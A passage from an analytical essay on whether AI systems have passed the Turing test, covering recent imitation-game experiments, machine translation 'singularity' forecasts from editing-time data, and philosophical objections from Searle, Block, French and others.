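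That seems right, but there are hints that more time helps the judges. Among online participants, LLaMa's win rate was 65% in the five-minute games and 56% in the 15-minute games, while ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Each drop could be due to chance (a gap as large as LLaMa's would occur by chance about one time in nine), but both are in the predicted direction. Within the five-minute games, judges also did better against LLaMa when the chat lasted longer, but in the 15-minute games the number of messages made no difference.

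Experiments in which people read finished conversations had similar results. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues), an early version of the study with 1,916 human judges, found that judges did only slightly better as conversations grew longer, although the best language models became somewhat less convincing when the researchers doubled the length to 48 messages. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared real online group discussions with machine-written ones. Length had no significant effect overall, though readers were most accurate with threads of eight posts and close to chance with 16, possibly because they lost concentration.

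In the longest recent test, held in Finland, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people each question another participant and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, with no time limit. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

Colloquial Finnish was what best helped ChatGPT pass as human, although the researchers had predicted that it would fail. Models learn from far less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In earlier games with human players, even the Finnish-born children of Somali immigrants had found it hard to pass as majority Finns. When judges relied on language, they took slang as a sign of a human, and their wrong answers outnumbered their right ones by 35 percentage points. They did better when they asked about memories,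 tastes and routines.

The result is weaker than the long playing times suggest. Each participant had to answer someone else's questions while asking their own, and the median judge asked only five. With 33 definite verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to over two-thirds. Every game used ChatGPT, so there was no control like ELIZA. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Specialists may know better than a random sample of Finns which questions would expose a machine.

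### Would better judges catch it?

Jones and Bergen's judges were ordinary people with no training, no practice with feedback and no special reward for being right. Jones and Bergen defend this choice by noting that none of the traits they asked judges about, including age, education, knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use, consistently predicted accuracy. They also argue that a lay judge is part of the standard test.

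However, people who use chatbots every day are not necessarily experts at detecting them. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same language tasks to 33 AI experts, the experts recognised machine answers more accurately than other people did. Many of the models in that study are old, and the experts could not ask questions, so it shows only that expertise can help. Jones and Bergen recommend tests with experts in AI or psychology, rewards for accuracy, and conversations of an hour or more. Their data suggest that experts would do better, since few untrained judges thought of the tactics associated with correct verdicts, and an expert would probably use them in every game.

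### Who deserves the credit for the prompt?

GPT-4.5 went from 36% to 73% because Jones and Bergen told it what kind of person to be, so one could argue that they passed the test by using the machine. They answer that every program, including ELIZA, depends on human instructions, and that a model without any would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave this way without a prompt. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) have begun work on this in *HAL*. They used a language model to extract 2,735 statements about what separated people from machines in 557 of Jones and Bergen's games, to guide efforts to make models more human-like.

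Still, Jones and Bergen accept that the need for the prompt shows the models lacked something. According to UC San Diego, Bergen said the models could appear human but were less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

In the Finnish experiment, Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write its own prompt, which they then used in every game. They added one instruction, that each answer should have about as many words as the human's. This helped the model, which never saw the human's answers and could not have matched their length alone. But ChatGPT created the character itself, and the judges did no better than chance. It seems that by 2026 at least one model could work out for itself how to seem human, although it would take a larger experiment to be sure.

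### Machines that speak

All of these tests used typed text, and the results with voices are very different. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking to nine speech systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, mostly for 20 to 60 seconds. They asked 397 people to listen and decide whether the second speaker was human. Listeners called the systems human between 7% and 31% of the time, and real people human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

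The systems failed even though the researchers had made things easier for them. They told some of the systems to play a role and hide their identity, threw out recordings in which a system revealed what it was, and evened out the pauses. They also left out many human conversations with interruptions, which most systems could not imitate, and the listeners couldn't ask questions. The systems came close to human standards of logic and memory, but their rhythm was too regular, and they rarely hesitated, said "um" or breathed audibly. Familiarity with AI did help here, as the most experienced listeners were right 79% of the time and the least experienced 64%.

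Li and colleagues finished collecting these judgments in September 2025, and speech systems have had more than a year to improve since then. Most of the flaws the researchers found were in how the machines sounded, which developers may find easier to fix than a failure to understand the conversation. But on this evidence, people would still have recognized a machine on the phone even if it could pass as human in a text chat.

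### Can software tell the difference?

Some software can find differences that people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gave newer language models pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's experiments and asked which conversation was between two humans. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was correct about 78% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 76%. The original judges, who could ask whatever they liked, picked the human in 53% of the 1,023 games. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark uses only 557 of the games and presumably includes some against easy opponents such as ELIZA. A program that asked its own questions might do better than these models, which could not follow up on suspicious answers because they only had finished transcripts.

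Zhang and colleagues likewise found that simple programs trained to tell human answers from machine ones did so much better than people. Their human judges recognised human contributions to a conversation 66% of the time and machine contributions 47% of the time, for an average of about 57%.

Chatbots without special training can be very poor at detecting AI. The nine AI models that Li and colleagues tried could not reliably tell human speech from synthetic speech, whereas a program they built to score 18 features of a conversation did well. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports a study in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. A chatbot would get a similar result if it assumed nearly everybody was human. It can't make this mistake when it is given two transcripts and told that one is human, which may be part of the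 reason language models did so well on *Inverse Turing Bench*.

Detectors can also rely on misleading cues, as the ones that flagged essays by non-native English speakers did. And when a detector finds a real clue, that can help developers remove it. *HAL* and *Inverse Turing Bench* draw on the same experiments, the first to make machines more human-like and the second to measure how well machines can detect other machines. A high score against last year's imitators is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will do against next year's.

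### Which reading has been met?

Machines have met the weak reading of the indistinguishability criterion. Given a suitable prompt, at least three language models have held typed conversations of five or 15 minutes in which ordinary judges could not pick out the human. The Finnish experiment suggests that this result is not limited to English or to prompts that researchers write.

Nobody seems to have tested the strong reading with expert judges, many hours of conversation and unrestricted topics. The existing results are evidence that the systems in these experiments don't meet it, because GPT-4.5's win rate was higher than a perfect imitator's would be and software could find differences in the transcripts. It is unknown whether an expert could distinguish a person from a newer model trained to imitate many kinds of people instead of one introverted teenager.

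## Can translation data show how close the threshold is?

Machines have passed a short conversation test, but the results don't show how quickly machines are approaching a harder one, because nobody has repeated the same test with similar judges every year for a decade. Translation data comes closer to such a series, because professional translators have corrected machine output for years and their software records how long they take. In 2022, Translated used these records to forecast the singularity, the point where checking a machine's work takes no longer than checking a colleague's.

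### Seconds per word

Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* explains the company's measure, Time to Edit. A translator checks and corrects a machine's suggested translation of a sentence in Matecat, an editing program, and the company divides the time this takes by the number of words in the original sentence. A 20-word sentence that takes 40 seconds scores 2 seconds per word. The published figure is the average over a huge number of sentences.

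Measuring time has an advantage over counting changes. A translator can take a long time to notice and understand a single wrong character, but a program that counts edits would record only a minor change.

Warner, in *The Great Gap*, explains the target of one second per word as the time a translator needs to read a word, see that it suits the text and move on. The company Translated assumes that a colleague's translation needs no changes, so its threshold is perfect translation, a higher standard than most human work meets. By the company's own count, text still contains about 10 errors per thousand words after a top translator has reviewed it.

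Translated drew on a collection of more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers, whom it describes as the highest performers on Matecat. It kept only completed, high-quality jobs in six languages for which machine translation already worked well: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. It left out:

- sentences that the translator did not change;
- sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, which suggested an interruption or unusual difficulty;
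- sentences that matched an earlier translation in a stored database;
- conversions between varieties of one language, such as British and American English;
- jobs for large customers, whose customised systems do much better than average.

### A straight line to 2027

According to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023), the average fell from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds by the time of the announcement, or about 0.21 seconds a year over seven years. At that rate, it would fall by another second and reach the target in four to five years, around 2027. The company's head of content told Warner that this could happen any time from 2027 to 2029.

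The line cannot stay straight for long after that, because it would reach zero in about 2031, and checking a translation always takes some time. The date of the singularity depends on where the line bends. Suppose the time above one second, which is due to the machine's mistakes, shrinks by the same proportion every year. That proportion would have to be about 12% to fit the figures for 2015 and 2022.

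| Year | Straight line | Slowing curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.5 s | 3.5 s |
| 2017 | 3.1 s | 2.9 s |
| 2022 | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 2027 | 0.9 s | 1.5 s |
| 2032 | −0.1 s | 1.3 s |

On the slowing curve, the average would not fall to 1.1 seconds until about 2040, and it would never reach one second. *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* (Warner) gives a figure of around three seconds for 2017, which fits both columns. Translated has much more detailed data and calls the trend "surprisingly linear", so the straight line may well describe the past better. But the two columns differ by at most about 0.2 seconds before 2022, and they lead to completely different predictions of when the threshold will arrive.

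Translated's explanation for the straight line is also a reason to doubt that it will continue. The company suggests that each step towards human quality takes exponentially more resources than the last, and that computing power, data and the efficiency of algorithms have grown fast enough to meet that need. If any of them grew more slowly, editing time would fall more slowly too. Marco Trombetti, Translated's chief executive, conceded in MultiLingual's *The approaching singularity* that progress might become more complex near the end and that "maybe it will take more years".

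### What the line leaves out

The exclusions are also a problem because Translated removed sentences that needed no changes, reasoning that they provide no information about editing. Those are the sentences that take one second per word.

Suppose a machine gets half of its sentences right, and translators spend one second per word on these and three on the rest. The true average is 2 seconds per word, but the sample contains only the faulty sentences, so its average is 3. If the machine improves until it gets 90% right, and the remaining 10% are hard sentences that still take 3 seconds per word, the true average drops to 1.2 seconds while the sample average stays at 3. Translation could become almost perfect without the published average reaching one second, because a sentence that needs correcting will usually take longer than one that only needs reading.

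This exclusion probably makes progress look slower, as does leaving out the large customers, so the company doesn't seem to have simply picked flattering data. But its choice of languages probably makes progress look faster. Trombetti told TNW that his forecast was for the top ten languages and text of average complexity, and that for some rare languages and subjects the moment "may never come". The company sells machine translation and chose the measure, the languages and the exclusions itself, and an outside group might have chosen differently.

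Editing can also get faster for reasons other than better translation. Translated considered two, improvements to Matecat and changes in the translators' own standards, and judged both negligible because the time spent on perfect translations stayed stable and the finished work contained about as many errors as before. That reasoning is reasonable, and it also partly addresses the worry that translators now hurry because they earn less. A professional Japanese–English translator, commenting on Language Log's *Machine translators vs. human translators* in January 2025, wrote that rates had halved in ten years and that clients wanted everything as soon as possible. If translators were rushing Translated's jobs, the finished work should have contained more errors, unless the machines had improved enough to offset the rushing.

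The translation system also changed over time. The earliest data come from Google's statistical system, later data from Google's neural one, and the most recent mainly from Translated's own ModernMT, introduced in 2018. This is fine for measuring how good the available systems are. But ModernMT learns from each correction, so part of the fall may come from the system adapting to its users' preferences, which is useful to them but isn't the same as translating better in general.

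Even the one-second target depends on who is checking. WMT, an annual conference, compares translation systems by having people mark errors in their output. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that this took an average of 0.3 seconds per source word for English–Ukrainian and 1.5 seconds for English–Russian, and that a group's speed did not predict how well its members agreed. Marking errors is a different task from correcting them, but the gap between these two averages is larger than the distance Translated's line still had to cover to reach the target.

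Finally, the translators knew they were correcting a machine, and nobody asked them to tell its work from a person's. A translation might need no corrections and still have a recognisable machine style. A person and a machine can also have equal averages but make different kinds of mistakes. For example, a tired person might make many small slips, while a machine might make one disastrous error.

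### The forecast moves to 2025

When Translated launched Lara, its newer translation system, apparently in 2024, Trombetti brought the date forward. *Translator aims for singularity* (Sold) quotes his promise that "next year" Lara would match human performance and even reach one second per word. *The translation singularity* (2026), from a rival company's blog, gives 2025 as the target year and notes that the year has passed.

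At the launch, Trombetti offered error counts as evidence. He said Lara had gone from 11 errors per thousand words to 2.5 in a year, which was fewer than the 4.6 made by an average professional translator but more than the 1 made by a perfect one. But in 2022 Translated had put typical machine output at about 50 errors per thousand words. A twentyfold improvement in two years is possible, though different texts or counting methods could explain part of the difference.

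In Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities*, three professional reviewers checked each translation of 300 English sentences into nine languages without knowing which system had produced it. At least two of the three approved 65% of Lara's translations for professional use, and between 54% and 58% of those from Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-4o. It is hard to know what Lara's rejection rate of about a third means, because the test included no human translations and the reviewers might have rejected many of those too. The same page has a chart of progress towards "language singularity", now measured in errors instead of seconds.

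In July 2026 the company announced a third version. According to Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026), blind human evaluations placed it first on the WMT25 test, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement names only machines as competitors. The straight line from 2022 predicts an editing time of about 1.1 seconds for 2026, but the announcement gives no editing time and doesn't mention the singularity.

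### Human parity in 2018 and since

Warner recounts an earlier confident forecast from 1954, when researchers from Georgetown University and IBM said they would need at most five years to perfect machine translation from Russian into English.

In 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. The team defined parity as "no statistically significant difference" between the quality scores of machine and human translations. Other researchers soon found a difference. Samuel Läubli and colleagues at the University of Zurich found that raters preferred the machine's version 50% of the time when they saw single sentences, but only 37% of the time when they saw whole documents. A sentence can look fine by itself and still use the wrong name or pronoun for someone mentioned earlier. Antonio Toral and colleagues re-examined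 the same claim that year and found that professional translators were better than non-experts at telling the machine's translations from human ones.

Both objections were right about the systems of 2018, but machines still did well when organisers of later evaluations tried to address them. Kocmi and colleagues used whole documents, all originally written in the source language, and mostly professional or specially qualified raters. Human translations finished in the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that included them, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled or beat them in ten.

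The change seems to have come quickly. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) reexamined WMT's most detailed human evaluations in *REBEAL* and found that the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year, it came eighth out of 15 from English into Spanish, and the two human versions from English into German came sixth and ninth out of 19. Spanish and German are among Translated's six languages, so the best machines may have caught up with professionals on ordinary text about three years before the straight line reaches its target.

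But how close machines seem to the threshold depends on which human translators they are compared with. In the 2023 Chinese–English evaluation, which Kim and colleagues count as the one exception in those two years, the human translation came 12th out of 16, with errors in 87% of its passages. Kocmi and colleagues note that professionals produce WMT's human translations, but without the checking that a sworn or published translation would get. In the 2025 results for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini finished ahead of the human translation with a practically useless score of 9.8 out of 100, against 9.6.

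Some machine translations can now be told apart from human ones because they are better, much as GPT-4.5 was too convincing in conversation. From English into Russian, Gemini scored 83.4 and the human translation 70.5. The Serbian translations also differed in kind. An experienced researcher marked up 40 documents again and found that Gemini made fewer errors than the human translator, but slightly more of the human's text was exceptionally natural and idiomatic (4.2% of words, compared with about 3.5%).

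### Difficult sentences

Average scores can hide rare but serious failures. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 texts and other items that people can translate but most leading systems cannot. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses, although holding the men's record means they are men. Each item comes with rules for checking that a translation avoids this kind of mistake. On the part of the collection used for scoring, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 40% of the time and Lara (version unclear) between 1% and 5%.

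Contributors chose examples that machines got wrong, so these scores do not describe everyday translation. The human translations passed at least 90% of the time, but the contributors who wrote them also wrote the rules. A small follow-up with 22 other bilingual raters is more informative. Before seeing the rules, they gave the human translations an average of 81 out of 100 and Gemini's 77. Afterward, the averages were 91 and 68. The gap grew from four points to 23 once the raters knew what to look for, much as the Zurich raters noticed more when they had the whole document.

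Easy tests can have the same effect as uninformed raters. *North Small Translate* (2026), a technical report from the AI company Cohere, describes an expanded version of WMT's 2024 test as mostly "solved" by the best systems, and the 2026 test as significantly harder. A machine could therefore reach parity on one test and fall short on a later, harder one without getting any worse.

### From translation to intelligence

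Translated called its threshold the singularity because, it argued, language is the most complex problem in AI and translating well takes "accurate modeling of reality". The example of the nurses partly supports this, since choosing the right Czech word depends on knowing who can hold a men's record. But cases like this are rare in ordinary text, and an average editing time mostly reflects routine sentences, which a system may translate well from familiar patterns.

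Some systems translate better than people into one language and very badly into another. In the 2025 evaluation, Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 80.2 from English into Russian, almost ten points above the human translation. From English into Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, it scored 1.7, while the human translation scored 92.6. Someone who saw only the Russian results might have concluded that the system had mastered translation, and perhaps that it understood the text.

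Trombetti's own plans for translators also depend on AI falling well short of general intelligence. He expects translators to move into "cultural mediation", handling emotions and differences between cultures, and Translated predicts that requests for professional translation will grow at least tenfold. An AI that equalled human intelligence could do the cultural mediation too, leaving little work for the people Translated expects to hire.

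## Does passing as human show that a machine matches human intelligence?

A translation test measures one skill, and a system can have that skill while lacking most others. A conversation test seems harder to pass with only a few skills, because the judge can change the subject and ask the candidate to explain a joke, find the flaw in an argument or comfort someone whose dog has died. A machine that replied as people do to anything a judge could type would apparently need every mental ability that people can show in writing. This is the best reason to treat indistinguishability as a sign of human-level intelligence.

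Turing pointed out that examiners already use oral examinations to find out whether students really understand something or have only "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined examining a machine about a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner mentions Christmas, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. To keep giving such answers, the machine would have to know about metre, flattery and Christmas, and how they affect one another.

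The example was a reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor who had said in 1949 that a machine equals a brain only if it writes a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing answered that, taken to the extreme, this view means we can know that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. People avoid this difficulty, he wrote, through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most supporters of Jefferson's objection to accept the imitation game as a test rather than doubt that other people think.

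Kurzweil (2002) made a stronger claim in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, part of an exchange of essays about his bet with Kapor. He concluded that an AI would have to "surpass native human intelligence" to pass a valid test, because a machine has no childhood or family to describe and must invent a life and defend it under questioning. This is harder than telling the truth, even for people. His conclusion depends on the length of the test. The machine has to keep its invented life consistent through two hours of questions in the bet, but through only about four answers in a typical five-minute chat.

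The argument from open-ended questions has a gap, because a machine can decline nearly every difficult question without giving itself away. A judge can ask about any field, but most people know little about most fields. In one of Turing's own examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the player replies, "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." A human could plausibly give that answer, and it takes no poetic ability. Eugene Goostman's programmers had it pose as a 13-year-old boy, who would be expected to know even less than an adult. Passing a short test therefore shows, at most, that the machine can do what the person it pretends to be would do in a short chat.

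### Kapor's case from experience

Kapor agreed that the test was demanding, but thought a machine would fail it. He argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that people's bodies, surroundings and emotions shape everything they think. A computer has no senses or feelings, so a clever judge could expose it by asking about experiences it has never had. Kurzweil planned for his machine to learn by reading scanned books. Kapor replied that most knowledge of physical and emotional life is tacit, meaning that people cannot put all of it into words, so it wouldn't be in the books.

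Kurzweil conceded that most experience is not book learning. He expected machines to have real or virtual bodies, to learn by dealing with people directly, and to copy the brain's methods, including those behind emotion. Because the test measures performance, he thought a machine needed only the outward abilities that go with consciousness, such as reflecting on itself.

Neither of them foresaw how machines would pass the short tests. The successful models had no bodies, and their developers had not reverse-engineered the brain. The models learned largely from text, which is close to the method Kapor expected to fail, yet judges did especially badly when they asked about human experiences. Many people mention running across a hot beach to the water, for example, and a model that has read enough of these remarks can talk convincingly about how hot sand feels, even though nobody writes a full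 account of it. The test among rock climbers suggests that Kapor may still be right about longer and more expert questioning.

But if a machine did fail in the way Kapor expected, it would be because it had not lived a human life. It might still be better than any person at mathematics or engineering.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued that a machine might understand nothing even if no judge could ever tell it from a human. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, based only on their shapes. The people outside are giving him stories and questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers, but he doesn't know this. If the rules are good enough, nobody can distinguish his answers from a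 native speaker's. He can correctly answer that a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger did not eat it, without knowing that the story is about a hamburger. A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand the story either.

The usual answer is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. The computer scientist John McCarthy disagreed. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) calls the man Mr Hyde and the process he carries out Dr Jekyll. Jekyll may know Chinese even though Hyde doesn't, provided the process meets the other conditions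 for understanding.

Searle finds it absurd that a person and some bits of paper could together understand what the person does not. His example is persuasive largely because readers picture a man with a manageable rule book. A language model the size of LLaMa-3.1-405B, which contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, does about 800 billion additions and multiplications to produce one word or part of a word. Doing one per second by hand, Searle would need over 25,000 years. This is a good reason not to trust anyone's intuition about whether such a system understands anything, though it doesn't prove that it does.

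Searle's argument doesn't limit what the machine can do, since he assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. If the room could also design better rooms, Good's intelligence explosion could begin without anybody inside understanding it. The Chinese room is therefore a much bigger problem for definitions of the singularity that require a self-aware machine, such as Espinosa's, than for definitions based on what machines can do.

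### A machine with every answer stored

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that a machine with no intelligence could converse perfectly. He imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. To give the machine a consistent personality, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

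Block compares his machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man appears to play brilliantly, but his games are no evidence that he is clever. Similarly, passing the test would not predict anything else the machine could do, because it would be helpless once the hour-long test ended.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied that nobody could ever build Block's machine. His *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) examines how long a test a memorising machine could pass under the laws of physics, and his *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the answer as no more than a few seconds. A message of 300 characters, the limit in Jones and Bergen's experiments, has more than 10^400 possible forms even if the judge uses only lower-case letters and spaces, while the observable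 universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Block's machine needs a stored reply to each of these messages, including random letters, which a few of Jones and Bergen's judges did type.

Block needs such a machine only to be possible in principle, because he is attacking the idea that intelligence is just the capacity for sensible conversation. His argument succeeds unless the machine is intelligent, as McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, thinks it might be. If the table's makers ran a program that modelled a human mind on every possible input and saved the results, the table could be the same program with its work done in advance. McDermott argues that the table might then have whatever mental states the program had. That is hard to accept, since a recording of a clever conversation isn't clever. But Shieber's reply is enough for anyone who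 wants to use the test as evidence about real machines.

Language models are not machines like Block's either. They memorise some of the text they learn from, but 405 billion numbers are far too few to hold a reply to every possible message, so they must produce most replies some other way, which could still be shallow. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk, and a model might handle the weather and weekend plans by following very common patterns.

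### Seeing minds in simple programs

A machine doesn't need an impossible table to pass as human if its judges are easy to fool. Block describes how ELIZA fooled people with about 200 lines of code. The program looked for keywords and ranked them, so if a user typed that her father was afraid of everybody, it responded to "father" and might ask what else came to mind when she thought of him. It also saved sentences that contained "my". When a new message had no keyword, it could ask whether the message was related to one of those earlier sentences, which must have looked like careful listening. The secretary of ELIZA's inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

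But she was not trying to find out what it was, and Block admits that ELIZA rarely fooled people for long if they set out to test it. A test with suspicious judges and a human rival is much better. Jones and Bergen's experiments had both, but GPT-4o with the short prompt still did no better than ELIZA. GPT-4o could explain a poem or repair a computer program, and ELIZA could do neither, so any reasonable measure of intelligence would have put GPT-4o far ahead.

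Block thought it silly to let a machine's intelligence depend on how gullible people are. The strong reading avoids this problem by requiring that no judge could tell the machine from a human. Block also worried that good judges might reject an intelligent machine because of its "machinish" style. The strong reading makes this problem worse, since the best possible judge could identify the machine from the slightest trace of that style.

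### The Seagull Test

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French compares Turing's game to a flawed test for flight. He imagines a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they can never distinguish it from a seagull on their radar screens. Their test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and hummingbirds. It tests for flying as a Nordic seagull does it, and French thinks Turing's game likewise tests for human intelligence. He accepts that anything that passed would be intelligent, but he expects that only something with human experience of the world could pass.

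French suggested questions that would expose any other candidate by drawing on what he called subcognitive associations, which people form over a lifetime without noticing. The judge might ask the candidates to rate "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as the name of a teddy bear or a glamorous film star, dry leaves as hiding places, or purses as weapons. The judge polls ordinary people beforehand, asks both candidates the same 50 to 100 questions and picks the one whose answers are closer to the poll. French says "Flugly" works for a teddy bear because it reminds people of "snugly" and "cuddly" as well as "ugly", which a machine could not learn from a dictionary. Ten years later, in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he argued that such questions could reveal even physical differences between the candidates. He called the test "too hard and too anthropocentric" for any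 machine that was not a "carbon copy" of a person.

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, showed that a computer could answer some of these questions without a body. To rate "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear, a glamorous actress and an accountant in a W. C. Fields film, Turney used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to look for words beginning with "Flu". Of roughly 509,000 pages that mentioned both "teddy" and "bear", 421 had such a word close to "bear", many of them presumably about bears called Fluffy. The count was one in about 12,000 pages for "glamorous" and "actress", and four in about 22,000 for "movie" and "accountant". A formula Turney had fixed in advance turned these figures into scores out of ten, giving the bear 10, the accountant 2 and the actress 1. French's own intuitions put the three in the same order. Turney himself worked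 out how to turn each question into a search, but the program supplied the associations that French had said it could not have.

So French, like Kapor, underestimated how much of people's experience can be recovered from text. The point of his parable still holds, and Turney agreed with him that the test is too strong and that a truly alien intellect would fail it. A machine might rate purses very oddly as weapons and still be a superb engineer. Even if each of its ratings were only slightly odd, a patient judge could eventually identify it from their combined oddity.

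### Hiding what a machine can do

The problem is worse for machines that are better than people. Turing noted that a man pretending to be a computer would be given away at once by his slow, inaccurate arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. Similarly, a machine that can translate fifty languages or check a long calculation in a second has to hide that ability to pass as a person, and failing to hide it doesn't show that the machine lacks intelligence.

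One could reply that an intelligent machine would be able to pretend to be human. Block distinguishes a capacity from a disposition, since a machine may be able to do something but never do it, for example because it believes that doing so is against its interests. If the criterion required only the capacity to pass, a chatbot that always admits to being an AI would not be a counterexample. This change is sensible, and the persona prompt that doubled GPT-4.5's win rate suggests that models can have this capacity without using it.

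Imitation is a specific skill, and a machine could lack it and still be intelligent. How well the children of Somali immigrants in Finland pass as majority Finns would be a poor measure of their intelligence. Similarly, a machine that thinks very differently from any human might never learn to pass as one, whatever else it can do.

As McDermott points out, Turing meant passing the test to be sufficient for intelligence, not necessary, so this objection does not apply to him. But it is a serious objection to using the test to define the singularity. A definition must give conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient, and this one would exclude a machine that designed ever better successors but could not hold a casual conversation.

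### Ability and resemblance come apart

The ability to hold a convincing conversation and the ability to do advanced intellectual work have not arrived together in machines. Nobody could observe this until recently, because machines had neither. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus denies that language models have general intelligence but accepts that they have found correct solutions to some open problems in mathematics. Few people could solve such problems, so a judge who received a solution from a chatbot would take it for a machine or a very unusual person.

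The speech systems that Li and colleagues tested came close to human standards of logic and memory, but listeners still recognized them as machines by the way they sounded.

Present systems also have uneven abilities. When translating into Czech, leading models that do well on standard translation tests referred to two nurses who share a men's record as women. A person who could solve an open problem in mathematics would normally also notice that the holders of a men's record are men.

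GPT-4.5 provides the clearest evidence that a model can seem more human without becoming more capable. The persona prompt made it pass as human but did not improve its reasoning. Greater ability can also make passing harder, since a model that gets better at mathematics has to hide that skill to seem human.

### Has AI already reached human level?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence". In their view, people resist this conclusion because they are confused about what general intelligence requires and hold machines to unfair standards.

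*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* cites GPT-4.5's 73% win rate as evidence, along with results in mathematics, science, coding and creative writing. The win rate is the weakest evidence because it depended so heavily on the prompt, while the mathematical results are much stronger. The comment also acknowledges that many experts disagreed, citing a March 2025 survey in which 76% of leading researchers thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. However, the researchers were predicting where those methods would lead, and a good deal has happened since.

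Marcus objects that even impressive success on individual tasks is not general intelligence, and that Chen and colleagues reach their conclusion by departing from the historical meaning of AGI. The mistranslation involving nurses supports the first point, since a model can do well on a standard test and still mishandle a sentence that most people would understand. Marcus also contrasts intelligence with "increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations". This is less persuasive, because knowing that a system is statistical is not enough to predict what it will be unable to do.

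Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* takes a position closer to Searle's. It treats intelligence as an inner state that makes a being doubt and weigh evidence, and criticises Chen and colleagues for judging it by outward function. Instead, it recommends clear descriptions of what machines do. This advice would be useful even to people who accept the *Nature* comment, because the two sides disagree much more about what to call the models' abilities than about what those abilities are.

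### Testing work instead of resemblance

A test of ability could drop the requirement that the machine pass as human. The computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed such a test, the Turing-AGI Test, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The candidate, a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom for video calls. A judge designs several days of work with ongoing feedback, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

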